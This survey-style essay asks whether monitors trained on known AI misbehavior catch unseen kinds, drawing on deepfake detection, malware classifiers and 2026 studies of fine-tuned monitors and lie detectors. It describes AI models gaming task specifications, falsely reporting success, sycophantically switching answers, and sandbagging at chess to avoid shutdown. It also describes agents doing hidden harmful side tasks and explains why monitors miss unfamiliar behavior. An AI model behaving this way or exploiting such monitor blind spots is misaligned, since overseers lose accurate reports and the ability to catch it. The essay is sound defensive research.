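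| Source of the fakes | Real images passed | Fakes caught |
|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 98.6% | 62.9% |
| GauGAN | 99.4% | 59.1% |
| Guided diffusion | 99.1% | 4.7% |
| Latent diffusion | 99.6% | 3.1% |
| DALL-E (open-source version) | 99.6% | 4.9% |

In the last three rows, the detector called almost everything real, so its overall accuracy of about 52% is not the result of random guessing.

Ojha and colleagues then plotted the network's internal features for four groups of images: ProGAN fakes, latent-diffusion fakes, and the real images used to train each generator. The ProGAN fakes formed one tight cluster. The other three groups, including the diffusion fakes, were mixed in a second, looser cluster. They call the real class a "sink" that holds anything without the marks of a GAN.

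Their explanation is that spotting a fake is easier than learning all the ways an image can be real. The GAN images they analyzed had a repeating pattern in their frequency spectra, and the diffusion images and real photographs did not. Checking for that pattern was enough to classify the training images, so training did little to make the network learn what real photographs have in common.

Diffusion images may have their own marks, but a detector has no way to learn that those marks matter. Suppose the two-feature monitor had a third input that was zero in every training example. Training would never change that input's weight. If the weight started at zero, a new kind of misbehavior could have an enormous value on the third input without raising the score.

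A lower threshold doesn't solve the problem. Ojha and colleagues chose the best threshold for each test set, an advantage a detector wouldn't have in practice. Average accuracy across 19 sets rose from 64.7% to 76.3%, but accuracy on latent diffusion reached only 63.2%.

In *Orthogonal Subspace Decomposition for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) saw the same imbalance develop during training. Their baseline detector fitted the fakes within a few iterations, while its loss (the error that training reduces) stayed about 100 times larger on real images. It also grouped unfamiliar fakes with the real images. Yan and colleagues think this happens because training sets contain only a few types of fakes, which are much alike, while the real images vary enormously.

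Their remedy, Effort, freezes the main components of a pretrained vision model's weights and trains only the rest. It did better than earlier detectors on their benchmarks, but its later results on scientific figures show that it is a partial remedy at best.

The training data for AI monitors probably has a similar imbalance, with only a few kinds of misbehavior but every sort of ordinary conversation. Developers also have a practical reason to want monitors to treat unfamiliar conversations as harmless by default, since a monitor that flagged whatever it didn't recognize would have trouble keeping false alarms to 1%.

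### Identity in face detectors

Recent work on images attributes this failure to detectors relying on what an image shows. In *When Detectors Forget Forensics*, Shuai, Fan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned CLIP to detect manipulated faces using FaceForensics++, a standard training set, then tested whether its features still depended on who was in the picture. For each dataset, they took the average similarity between images of the same person and subtracted the average similarity between images of different people. For a detector that responded only to traces of manipulation, this difference should be small.

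Fine-tuning reduced the gap from 0.333 to 0.317 on the familiar dataset but increased it on two unfamiliar ones, from 0.385 to 0.398 on Celeb-DF v2 and from 0.392 to 0.413 on DFDC. In all three datasets, misclassified images had a larger share of their features in the directions that encode identity. Shuai and colleagues call this "semantic fallback", meaning that the detector's features revert to the content of the picture when familiar traces of manipulation are absent.

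These differences are small, and they don't show that identity caused the errors. A more direct test removed part of the identity component from CLIP's original features and trained a linear classifier on the rest. At the best setting tried, the score rose from 66.4 to 67.8 on Celeb-DF v2 and from 65.7 to 67.0 on DFDC. The classifier scored about 85 on familiar faces, so the removal closed less than a tenth of the gap.

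Their full method suppresses the dominant content-related directions in CLIP's last four layers while the whole network trains. Trained with fakes only from ProGAN, it averaged 97.3% accuracy on 19 test sets, compared with 74.6% for a plain CLIP detector. But a high score on that benchmark doesn't guarantee good results on newer images, as SAFE showed.

Effort preserves the dominant directions in the vision model, while Shuai and colleagues suppress them, yet both methods improved transfer. It is therefore unclear whether knowledge of an image's content mainly helps a detector or mainly hinders it.

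### When monitors should fail in the same way

The two-feature example suggests that an AI monitor is likely to miss new kinds of misbehavior when the known cases share a cue that is stronger than whatever makes them bad, the new kinds lack that cue, and training includes too few counterexamples to make the monitor use the property all the kinds share.

The example also assumes that such a property exists. If flattery and a false report about a software test share no property that a monitor can compute, a monitor trained on one will place the other at (0, 0), and removing the cue won't help.

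The guard model that Feng and colleagues trained seems to meet these conditions fairly well. Most of its unsafe examples share an objectionable subject, which the grocery lie lacks. Some replies on objectionable subjects were probably labeled safe, and these could teach the monitor that the subject alone doesn't make a conversation unsafe. But they couldn't teach it that a polite "done" can be a lie, and the successful function calls, all labeled safe, would make it more likely to label such a lie safe.

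Under these conditions, a detector should have low recall on unseen kinds. But recall would also be low if the kinds had too little in common, so we can't tell from recall alone whether a surface cue is the cause.

### The argument from meaning

There is good reason to doubt that the results from images carry over to AI misbehavior. The traces in a fake image are by-products of particular software, and new software leaves new ones. Wang and colleagues' 2026 study of frequency bands describes vertical stripes in the spectra of ProGAN images and isolated spots in the spectra of Stable Diffusion images.

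One study tested whether the traces left by different image generators overlap. If two generators leave traces at separate frequencies, the difference between their spectra should equal the sum of each one's difference from real images. Across eight pairs of generators, the predicted and observed values had an average correlation of 0.87, ranging from 0.78 to 0.99. The study also found that existing detectors tended to group fakes by generator. A detector trained on one generator's traces has little to help it recognize fakes from a generator that leaves different traces.

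Harm, by contrast, depends on meaning. Before anyone fine-tunes a language model as a monitor, it has already been trained on text about many forms of fraud, cruelty and lying. It may therefore already compute something close to m, in which case the labeled examples only have to show that "unsafe" means m.

Suppose pretraining makes the real feature in the two-feature example four times as strong, so that unsafe training cases sit at (4, 3). The widest-margin boundary becomes 4m + 3s = 12.5. The unseen kind, at (4, 0), scores 16, so the monitor catches it. The harmless lookalike scores 9, so the monitor doesn't flag it. The labels are the same as before, and there are still no counterexamples.

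Pretraining also strengthens cues such as topic, tone and format, because a language model represents those too. If the strength of these cues, s, grows as much as the strength of the misbehavior signal, m, pretraining doesn't help the monitor. Some misbehavior is also hard to recognize from the wording alone. For example, "I've added it to your list" is a lie only because the function call failed, so the monitor has to compare the statement with the result of the call.

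Fine-tuning can also undo the benefit of a model's earlier training. Ojha and colleagues built a detector on an unchanged CLIP model, and it averaged 81.4% accuracy over the 19 test sets. When they instead trained all of CLIP on the ProGAN fakes, accuracy fell to 60.6%, slightly below that of an ordinary image-recognition network. If language models behave similarly, this is more of a concern for guard models, which developers fine-tune, than for probes, which leave the model unchanged.

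The same experiment weakens the contrast between images and text. A classifier using CLIP's unchanged features also worked in the other direction, when it was trained on latent-diffusion fakes and tested on GAN fakes. Fakes from very different generators must therefore have something in common, even if their most obvious traces don't overlap.

The two views make different predictions about monitors:

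| Test | If surface cues dominate | If knowledge of harm dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen kinds with an unfamiliar topic, tone or format | The monitor misses most of them | It catches them about as often as equally blatant known kinds |
| Harmless conversations that resemble known misbehavior | Many false alarms | Few false alarms |
| More kinds of misbehavior in training | Recall improves mainly on similar kinds | Recall improves on unseen kinds in general |
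| A better pretrained model with the same labels | Little improvement on unseen kinds | Clear improvement on unseen kinds |

The first two tests are most informative together. A monitor that misses the unseen kinds and also flags the lookalikes has probably learned a cue. If it misses the unseen kinds but doesn't flag the lookalikes, a cue is a less likely explanation. The monitor may have learned what is wrong with the known kinds, and the new ones may be wrong in some other way.

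## What does malware detection show about threats seen for the first time?

Antivirus companies have dealt with unfamiliar threats for decades, and testers have recorded how well the companies do. Malware resembles AI misbehavior more closely than fake images do. A program counts as malware because of what it does, and two programs can steal the same passwords with completely different code.

### Signatures and their successors

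A signature is a description of malware that somebody has already captured. The simplest is a hash, a short string computed from a file's entire contents. It identifies exact copies with almost no false alarms, but changing a single byte of the file produces a different hash. A byte pattern matches any file that contains a distinctive stretch of the captured code, so it can still match after other parts of the file change. A rule can combine several conditions, such as two particular pieces of text in a file below a certain size. Looser signatures cover more variants but risk matching more harmless files.

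An antivirus company can write a signature for a piece of malware only after someone has encountered it and the company has obtained a copy. Until customers download that signature, the malware gets past any defense that relies on signatures alone.

By 2011 hardly any antivirus product relied only on signatures of known malware, according to AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test August 2011* (2011). Antivirus programs also use heuristics, which look for suspicious traits without needing to match a particular sample. Behavioral rules watch a program as it runs and might stop one that starts encrypting a user's documents in bulk. These rules come closer to detecting the harm itself, but the program may do some damage before they stop it.

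Researchers train malware classifiers on large sets of labeled files. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025), in *EMBER2024*, describe each Windows file with 2,568 numbers, which cover features such as its size, the text inside it and the structure of its header. They then train many small decision trees to separate malicious files from harmless ones.

### Antivirus products without updates

In the early 2000s, some marketers claimed their products' heuristics caught up to 95% of new viruses. Marx, in *Retrospective testing*, thought 15% to 55% was more realistic for most scanners, based on a few small tests.

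AV-Comparatives, an independent testing organization, later ran much larger tests. For its *Retrospective / Proactive Test May 2010* (2010), it stopped updating 20 products on February 10 and tested them on 27,271 malware samples that appeared over the next eight days. The products caught between 11% and 63%. Lower detection didn't always mean fewer false alarms. Kingsoft had the lowest detection rate and 67 false alarms, while Microsoft caught 59% with only 3.

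Scores were much higher in AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2012* (2012) and AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2015* (2016):

| Products frozen in | Products | Samples | New malware from | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2010 | 20 | 27,271 | Eight days | 11–63% |
| August 2011 | 12 | 9,003 | Eight days | 41–68% |
| March 2012 | 18 | 4,138 | About one day | 47–95% |
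| March 2015 | 12 | 1,463 | Shortly after the freeze | 47–99%, including behavioral blocking |

This doesn't show that products got better at catching new malware. In 2011 several vendors declined to take part, including seven whose products had caught 50% or less the year before. The eleven products tested in both years averaged 54% in 2010 and 56% in 2011. In 2012 AV-Comparatives collected malware over a shorter period and used only one sample per variant, and it attributes the higher scores to these changes.

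Behavioral blocking helped some products a lot but added little to at least half of them. In 2012, when the testers ran the samples that scanning had missed, Bitdefender's total rose from 82% to 97% and PC Tools' from 53% to 82%. ESET and G DATA gained nothing.

Some products passed difficult cases to the user. In 2015 Emsisoft blocked 777 of the 1,463 samples by itself and asked the user what to do about another 667. AV-Comparatives gave half credit for those, which brought Emsisoft's score to 76%. The share actually blocked could be anywhere from 53% to 99%, depending on the user's answers.

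These tests mix new variants of old malware with new families (groups of related malicious programs), so they can't isolate performance on unseen kinds. Whether a file was new also depended on the vendor. While choosing samples in 2010, AV-Comparatives found that some vendors had seen certain files months or years before others had.

Critics complained that the tests cut products off from their vendors' online services. AV-Comparatives replied that those services mostly blocked files already known to be bad and usually couldn't classify a completely new one. AV-Comparatives' *Heuristic / Behavioural Tests* lists no test of this type after 2015, so the detection rates don't show how well current products perform.

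### How long zero-day attacks lasted

Testing a frozen product shows how many new threats get through, but not how long they can go unnoticed. *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013) describes the pair's study of how long they can, first published in 2012. A zero-day attack exploits a software flaw before it becomes public.

The researchers worked backward from publicly known flaws. For each one, they looked up the malware that exploited it and found the hashes of the matching files in records from Symantec, an antivirus company. Then they searched the download histories of 11 million computers for those files. They counted a zero-day attack if anyone had downloaded one of the files before the flaw became public.

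The search found 18 exploited flaws, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. The attacks lasted between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, and 312 days on average. Fifteen of the flaws led to attacks on fewer than 1,000 of the computers, but the Conficker worm infected about 370,000 machines over more than two months without detection.

These figures are also old, from 2008 to 2011, and they probably understate the problem. The download records began in February 2008, so some attacks may have started before then. The method also missed about eight known zero-day flaws a year and could not find attacks that nobody discovered later. However, the 312 days end when the flaw became public, which isn't necessarily when antivirus products began to catch the malware.

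### Splits that respect time

Researchers usually test learned malware classifiers on existing collections rather than waiting for new threats. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) showed that this can be misleading.

Ten-fold cross-validation, a common way to test classifiers, randomly splits a collection of apps into ten parts, trains on nine and tests on the tenth, then repeats until every part has been tested on. If the collection spans three years, a classifier can train on apps from 2016 and be tested on apps from 2014. It has also probably seen at least one member of every malware family, which can be enough to recognize many of that member's relatives. A deployed classifier, however, has to deal with families that didn't exist when it was trained.

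Pendlebury and colleagues proposed three rules for a realistic test:

1. Every app in the training set must be older than every app in the test set.
2. The malicious and harmless apps in each test period must come from the same span of time.
3. The share of malware in the test set must be close to the share in real use, which they put at about 10% for Android.

Without the second rule, the malware could be older than the harmless apps, and a classifier could then tell them apart by which versions of Android's functions they call, without learning what makes an app malicious.

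They tested two well-known classifiers on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. Drebin draws a linear boundary using traits such as the permissions an app requests, and MaMaDroid uses patterns in how an app calls Android's functions. The scores are F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged apps that are malicious) with recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| How the apps were split | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
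|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Test apps older than training apps | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malicious and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| All three rules followed | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Breaking the third rule can hide the whole problem. When malware made up 90% of both the training and test sets, MaMaDroid had an F1 of 0.97 under cross-validation and 0.96 when the test apps were newer. But a program that flagged every app in such a test set would have an F1 of 0.95, with a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 1.

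Pendlebury and colleagues also wanted a single number for how well a classifier holds up. Their "area under time", or AUT, takes a score f in each of N successive test periods, averages each neighboring pair, and then averages the results:

AUT = (1/(N − 1)) · Σ [f(xₖ) + f(xₖ₊₁)]/2, for k from 1 to N − 1

Suppose a classifier's F1 is 0.9 in the first period, 0.7 in the second and 0.5 in the third. The neighboring pairs average 0.8 and 0.6, so the AUT is 0.7. A classifier that stayed at 0.7 throughout would get the same AUT, even though its F1 in the last period would be 0.7 instead of 0.5.

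In the test, a deep-learning classifier had the best AUT over two years, 0.64, compared with 0.58 for Drebin. Drebin did better for the first few months, so a developer who retrains often might still prefer it. But the extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that classifiers may remain inconsistent over time even with retraining.

### Newer benchmarks

The decay is at least as bad over a longer period. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, collected just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, with 2015 missing. They trained four standard classifiers on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding back the last month of each year as a familiar test. These are the results for LightGBM, a decision-tree method that did best on the familiar apps:

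| Test apps | F1 | Miss rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014 | 0.97 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 0.59 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 0.47 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The miss rate is a better measure than F1 because F1 falls when malware becomes scarcer, even if the classifier misses the same share of it and raises false alarms at the same rate. LAMDA has less malware in 2017 and from 2023 onward, and F1 dropped most sharply from 2016 to 2017 and from 2023 to 2024. Scarcity may explain part of those drops, but it can't explain a miss rate of 64%.

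False alarms became slightly rarer as misses increased, so a developer who tracked only false alarms would have thought the classifier was improving. Haque and colleagues suggest that harmless apps changed less than malware. The pattern also fits the "sink" effect that Ojha and colleagues found, in which a detector classifies unfamiliar fakes as real. Lowering the threshold would catch only some of the missed malware, since the AUROC fell from 0.996 on the familiar apps to 0.78 on those from 2018 to 2025.

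The decline was also uneven. Scores were higher from 2019 to 2022 than in 2018, so the time since training only roughly predicts how unfamiliar the malware will be.

Detection is much better over a few weeks. Joyce and colleagues trained a classifier on a year of files and tested it on files from the next 12 weeks. It caught 94.5% of the malicious files at a 1% false positive rate. The test files included 75 malware families that were absent from the training set, each with at least ten files, which allowed something close to a test on held-out kinds.

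Joyce and colleagues report that the area under the classifier's precision-recall curve was 0.90 for the new families, compared with 0.997 on the full test set. They conclude that the classifier performs well on new versions of known families but clearly worse on new families.

The classifier may do worse on new families, but these two numbers can't show by how much, because the tests had different proportions of malicious files. The full test had 303,000 malicious and 303,000 harmless files, while the new-family test had 2,709 malicious files and the same 303,000 harmless ones. Suppose the classifier caught 94.5% of the malicious files in each test and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones. Each test would then have 3,030 false alarms. Precision would be 99% in the full test, with about 286,000 correct detections, but 46% in the new-family test, with about 2,560. Recall on the new families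 at the same threshold would have shown how much worse the classifier did, if at all.

A more useful comparison is with the benchmark's "challenge" set, 6,315 malicious files that all of the roughly 70 antivirus products on VirusTotal, a file-scanning service, missed at first. The score on that set, using the same harmless files, was 0.57. The score on the new-family test was far higher, even though malicious files were scarcer there, which should have lowered it. Whatever gets a file past every existing product evidently makes it much harder to detect than belonging to a new family does.

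Neither benchmark tests detection of malware that nobody has ever caught. EMBER2024 labels a file malicious if at least five unrelated antivirus products flag it in a repeat scan at least 30 days after it first appears, and harmless if none do. LAMDA also relies on antivirus detections. Malware that every product still misses would therefore be labeled harmless, and a classifier that flagged it would be marked wrong.

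Malware classifiers become less accurate over time both because new families appear and because known families change. *FARM* (2026) tests for the two types of change separately. *AndroTruth* (2025) isolates change within known families by training on earlier samples and testing on later ones from the same families. Its classifiers had to name the family rather than just flag the malware, and they did substantially worse on the later samples than when the data was split at random.

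Some malware families change much more than others. Of the ten families that appear in every year of LAMDA up to 2024, most kept fairly stable features, but three changed sharply around 2017 and 2018. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) likewise found that drift depends on the family, and that no single measure tracks it the same way in every family. A detector can therefore lose recall on one family it knows while still doing well on others.

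### Why anomaly detection saw little use

Anomaly detection seems to avoid these problems by flagging any network traffic that departs from normal, which is the same idea behind OOD detectors. Researchers had studied it since the 1980s, but network operators rarely used it. In 2010, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson tried to explain why in *Outside the Closed World*.

*Mind the Gap* (2020) summarizes their six reasons. One is that machine learning is better at finding similarities than differences. A spam filter has examples of both spam and ordinary mail, so it can compare a new message with both. An anomaly detector has only ordinary examples, so it must treat anything unlike them as suspect. That might be manageable if normal traffic were uniform, but it varies enormously.

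Even small error rates also cause serious problems. Suppose a network carries a million connections a day, ten of which are attacks. A detector that caught every attack but had a false positive rate of 1% would raise 10,000 false alarms along with the ten real ones. Even at 0.01%, there would be ten false alarms for each real one.

An alarm also has to mean something to the person who receives it. Sommer and Paxson called this difficulty the "semantic gap": an anomaly detector can establish that traffic is unusual, but the analyst needs to know whether it is an attack. An employee moving a large archive to a new server is unusual too. (OOD detectors for language models face the same problem.)

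The remaining two reasons are that sound evaluation is difficult and that attackers adapt. Only attackers adapting requires an adversary, so the other five reasons would apply to AI monitors even if no model tried to evade them.

Later experience has mostly supported the argument. In *Practical Machine Learning for Cloud Intrusion Detection*, Siva Kumar, Wicker and Swann (2017) of Microsoft write that conventional anomaly detection did not give analysts satisfactory results when they investigated incidents in the cloud. *Deployment Challenges of Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) adds that aging components and changes in operation alter what is normal in industrial plants, a problem that becomes apparent only in real deployments. According to *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (2026), security teams still depend heavily on rules because they need to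 understand alarms and tune the system to their own network, while research on protecting individual machines still favors anomaly detection and machine learning.

Learned classifiers have had more success than anomaly detectors, at least in antivirus software, and many antivirus products now include them. This fits Sommer and Paxson's point that machine learning is better at finding similarities than outliers, because these classifiers train on examples of both malicious and harmless files.

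But having both kinds of example isn't enough if the training data differ from the traffic being monitored. *Passive Hybrid Network-Based Intrusion Detection System (Hybrid-NIDS) Combining Suricata and Random Forest* (2026) describes a laboratory test of a classifier trained on a standard benchmark. The classifier caught 1 of 105 attacks, with no false alarms. Suricata, a widely used signature-based system, caught 61 and raised 97 false alarms. The test had only 538 events, so the exact rates are unreliable, but a recall of 1% is unlikely to be due to chance.

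### Differences from AI misbehavior

Malware authors change their programs to get past detectors. Some of the decay in LAMDA is therefore due to evasion rather than novelty, although Haque and colleagues also mention ordinary causes such as Android updates. Jailbreaks are the closest parallel in AI, since people rewrite them when they stop working. A coding agent that starts misreporting its results in a new way usually isn't reacting to a monitor, so monitors might decay more slowly than malware classifiers do. But kinds of AI misbehavior may have less in common than malware families, which often share code.

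Antivirus companies also have far more material to learn from. In the early 2010s, Dumitraş and Efstathopoulos's *Evaluating Operating System Security through Big Data Analysis* put the number of new malware variants at 800,000 a day. By comparison, Zhang found fewer than 200 severe misrepresentations in 8,600 coding sessions. An antivirus company can retrain on thousands of examples soon after a new malware family starts to spread, while an AI developer may have only a few examples of a new kind of misbehavior.

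Large security companies also exchange files and information about threats under sharing agreements, so what one company learns from a threat's first victim can help protect other companies' customers. AI developers would find this harder, because many of their examples are in private conversations with users. They also lack anything like the later scans that correct the labels in EMBER2024, because they don't have seventy other monitors that might flag a bad transcript a month after the first one missed it.

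## Do language models fine-tuned on known misbehavior recognize other kinds?

If recognizing misbehavior depends mainly on what a language model learned about harm in pretraining, labeled examples of one kind should be enough to make it flag others. Researchers tested this several times in 2026, and their results seem to conflict. One monitor appeared to get worse at catching a different kind of misbehavior after it was trained on insecure code. But another, trained on requests for help with cyberattacks, got most of the improvement on a new task that training directly on that task would have given it.

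### Specification gaming as the unseen kind

Yang and colleagues built AutoMonitor-Bench from 1,505 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answer the same request, but only one misbehaves, so a monitor can't tell them apart by topic.

The first of the benchmark's three categories, safety violations, includes insecure solutions to programming tasks and harmful answers to harmful questions. For sycophancy, Yang and colleagues took questions with known answers and added a misleading hint, such as a user saying they are certain the answer is D. They kept a case only if the model answered correctly without the hint and switched to the hinted answer with it.

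The remaining category is specification gaming, in which a model exploits a loophole in a task to look successful without doing what was asked. In one scenario, the task includes a note that the system will accept the model's own report of whether its tests passed. Two reviewers had to agree that a response was specification gaming and not a mistake.

Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small 4-billion-parameter model, to judge whether a response contains misbehavior. They trained separate monitors on parts of a set of 153,581 examples and one on the full set. Even the full set contained only safety violations and sycophancy, so specification gaming was an unseen kind of misbehavior for every monitor.

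Each cell below gives the miss rate, then the false positive rate.

| Training data | Insecure code | Sycophancy, questions | Gaming, code | Gaming, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 / 0.29 | 0.54 / 0.05 | 0.49 / 0.35 | 0.33 / 0.11 |
| Insecure code | 0.00 / 0.03 | 0.57 / 0.02 | 0.86 / 0.06 | 0.47 / 0.00 |
| Sycophancy, questions | 0.21 / 0.67 | 0.05 / 0.66 | 0.07 / 0.89 | 0.01 / 0.64 |
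| All | 0.00 / 0.02 | 0.17 / 0.16 | 0.70 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.02 |

After training on insecure code, the monitor missed almost no new examples of it, but its miss rate on gaming in code rose from 49% to 86%. The monitor trained on everything caught almost all the insecure code but missed 70% of the gaming in code.

The monitor trained on sycophantic answers to questions missed only 7% of the gaming in code, but it also flagged 89% of the harmless solutions. A monitor that flagged nine responses in ten at random would do about as well. Its false positive rate was between 64% and 93% across the benchmark's six test sets, and it wrongly flagged two thirds of the harmless answers even on the kind of question it had trained on. One possible cause is that it trained on many more bad answers than harmless ones, which could have happened because Yang and colleagues didn't require training examples to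 come in pairs.

### Did training make the monitor worse?

Yang and colleagues describe the rise in misses on gaming as negative transfer, meaning that training on one kind of misbehavior made detection of another worse. That seems too strong, because the monitors had different false positive rates.

The untrained model flagged 51% of the gaming in code, but also 35% of the harmless solutions. The monitor trained on everything flagged 30% and 7%. These monitors answer only yes or no, so we can't adjust a threshold to compare them at the same false positive rate. But if the underlying scores followed bell curves of equal width, the untrained model would catch only about 14% of the gaming at a false positive rate of 7%. On that estimate, training on other kinds of misbehavior roughly doubled recall. The same calculation shows no real improvement for the monitor trained only on insecure code,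 which caught 14% of the gaming when the untrained model would have caught about 13%.

The result for gaming in question answering is similar and doesn't depend on any assumptions about curves. Training on everything lowered recall from 67% to 65% but cut false alarms from 11% to 2%, a trade-off most developers would accept.

So the fine-tuned monitors probably kept their ability to tell gaming from honest work, but they became much less likely to flag anything that didn't look like their training examples, just as fake-image detectors pass unfamiliar fakes as real. A developer who saw nearly perfect results on insecure code would still have no reason to suspect that the monitors were missing 70% of the gaming.

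A larger model didn't fix the problem. When Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, training on everything reduced the share of gaming in code that the model flagged from 57% to 22%. But before training, the model hardly distinguished gaming from harmless solutions, since it also flagged 47% of the harmless ones. After training, it flagged only 0.7% of them.

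The gaming cases are also somewhat artificial. Yang and colleagues planted the loopholes because gaming is often impossible to distinguish from incompetence in naturally occurring failures. Gaming that a model develops on its own may look different, and could be easier or harder for a monitor to detect.

### Lies of a new type

Earlier lie detectors also transferred poorly, and one suspected reason was that they were trained on lies the model hadn't written itself. To avoid this, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, got open models to lie, then fine-tuned the same models to recognize those lies.

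A lie requires the speaker to know that the statement is false, so the researchers first had to establish what the model believed. They asked each question in a neutral setting, then again under pressure. If the second answer contradicted the first, they counted it as a possible lie. Finally, they gave GPT-5 the transcript and the correct answer and had it remove doubtful cases, which changed about a quarter of the labels.

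They used twelve settings and collected about 200,000 labeled examples from eight families of models. In one setting, the model acts as a spokesperson and denies a fact that it states correctly when asked neutrally. In another, a chess-playing model is told in its instructions that it will be shut down if its rating gets too high, and it sandbags, or hides its ability, by picking a worse move than it otherwise would. In a third, earlier examples teach the model that starred options in multiple-choice questions are correct, and then a star appears next to a wrong option. The model picks that option and justifies it without mentioning the star.

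Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to detect lies, using equal numbers of lies and truthful answers. They trained on half the types of lie and held out the other half for testing. On the types included in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the held-out types, it reached only 0.70–0.75, barely better than prompting the same model without fine-tuning.

The gap is even larger at the thresholds developers would use. If the scores for good and bad behavior follow bell curves of equal width, then at a 1% false positive rate, an AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to 50% recall, while an AUROC of 0.70–0.75 corresponds to only about 6–8%.

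Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and further training didn't improve results on the held-out types. Combining several types of lie in the training set didn't help either. In the image studies, by contrast, training on more generators clearly improved detection of new ones. But Park and Owens used thousands of generators, while Hopkins and colleagues had twelve settings to divide between training and testing.

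Some detectors did transfer to other types of lie. Those trained on one form of sycophancy worked reasonably well on other forms. Training on cases where the model denies being able to handle ASCII art helped to detect deliberate mistakes at chess. In both cases, the model pretends to lack an ability. Detectors trained on other types of lie almost never recognized sandbagging, and training on factual lies didn't carry over to lies told while playing a role. Hopkins and colleagues found that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their own categories of lie did.

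### Three explanations for the lie detectors' failure

Hopkins and colleagues suggest that when the model explains its answer, it may not have access to what caused it. In the star setting, it would then be making up a plausible reason for following the star rather than hiding the real one. A detector built from the same model has no better access to the cause. In support of this, they found that untrained models did better when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when asked about themselves.

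Another possibility is that some of the labeled lies were not intended to mislead. A model that is unsure of its answer may go along with whatever the user suggests. Hopkins and colleagues compare this to a stick insect, which fools predators without planning to. When GPT-5 checked the labels in one sycophancy setting, it changed 46% of them.

Their last explanation is that the context may change what the model believes. A model playing a company's spokesperson might hold different beliefs while in the role. If so, it isn't lying when it contradicts its earlier answer, and the detector would be learning to spot a change of context.

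All three would give the detector something easier to learn than deception, such as agreement with the user or denial of an ability. Hopkins and colleagues did not run experiments to tell the three apart.

Bad labels can't account for the whole failure, although two of the three explanations attribute it to them and what should count as a lie is open to dispute. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, reached an AUROC of 0.98–0.99 with only a prompt. No monitor could match the labels that closely if they were mostly noise. The sandbagging labels also seem fairly reliable, since GPT-5 agreed with a human reviewer on nine of ten examples, yet sandbagging was the type that other detectors were worst at recognizing.

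The Qwen figure isn't directly comparable with the fine-tuned Gemma detector's because each was tested on lies from its own model, and Qwen's lies may have been more obvious. Qwen scored so high before fine-tuning that it had little room to improve, so that part of the experiment was inconclusive.

All of these lies came from controlled settings, and Hopkins and colleagues didn't test lies that a model tells while working for a real user. They also fine-tuned only a small set of added weights. Training all of a model's weights might transfer differently.

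### From cyberattack requests to dangerous agents

The most encouraging result comes from Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* They fine-tuned Qwen3 models on around 50,000 short synthetic conversations in which an assistant fulfills a user's request. The label marks whether the user sought help with cyber harm, such as breaking into accounts or deploying malware. The model reads the conversation and a description of what to look for, then answers 1 or 0. Its score is the probability it gives to 1.

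They then tested it on long transcripts of AI agents doing coding work, which look quite different. In some transcripts, the agent also carries out a harmful side task that nobody requested. For this test, they changed the description to fit the new task.

Training on cyber harm produced 75% of the improvement that came from training directly on agent transcripts. It also raised an 8-billion-parameter model's AUROC from 0.84 to 0.94 when the model could reason before giving its verdict, even though the model had only produced a single digit in training.

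Cyber harm data also helped a monitor that already had some of the right examples. Martin and Roger added increasing numbers of cyber conversations to a fixed number of agent transcripts. Performance was still improving when the conversations outnumbered the transcripts 14 to 1.

The 75% figure depends on the directly trained monitor used for comparison. That monitor trained on only a few thousand agent transcripts, which came from different environments than the test transcripts. The cyber monitor had more than ten times as many examples. With equal amounts of data, or with training transcripts from the test environments, the directly trained monitor might have outperformed the cyber monitor by more.

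Other training sets, such as conversations about chemical weapons, transferred less well to the agent transcripts than cyber harm did. Martin and Roger also trained a model on a task unrelated to safety, telling positive movie reviews from negative ones. That model did surprisingly well on a different test, spotting a model secretly working on a math problem while answering a biology question. They traced this partly to the model's scores being very badly calibrated before this training. Some apparent transfer may therefore just be the model learning to give a sensible yes-or-no score.

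### Is closeness the explanation?

The three studies can be roughly compared by how much of the improvement from direct training carries over to held-out misbehavior. In the lie study, direct training raised AUROC by 0.35, from 0.60. Even if the held-out lies also started at 0.60, the detector gained only 0.10–0.15 on them, or 29–43% of the direct improvement, compared with 75% for the cyber monitor. The true share is probably lower, since the detector barely beat simply asking the model.

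An obvious explanation is that cyber harm is closer to sabotage by a coding agent than factual lies are to sandbagging. Cyber harm and sabotage both involve misusing computer systems, which fits the finding that cyber harm helped more than chemical harm. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes a similarly easy case. A guard model trained on a large collection of harmful and harmless prompts, with four randomly chosen topics removed, still recognized harmful prompts on those topics. Those prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts and were harmful in much the same way.

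Transfer seems to depend more on whether the monitor has to check for the same thing than on how similar the examples look. Training on insecure code did almost nothing for detecting gaming in code, though the two share a subject and a format. To find insecure code, the monitor has to spot a flaw in a program, while finding gaming requires comparing what the model did with what the task required. Conversations about cyberattacks look very different from transcripts of coding agents, yet training transferred between them.

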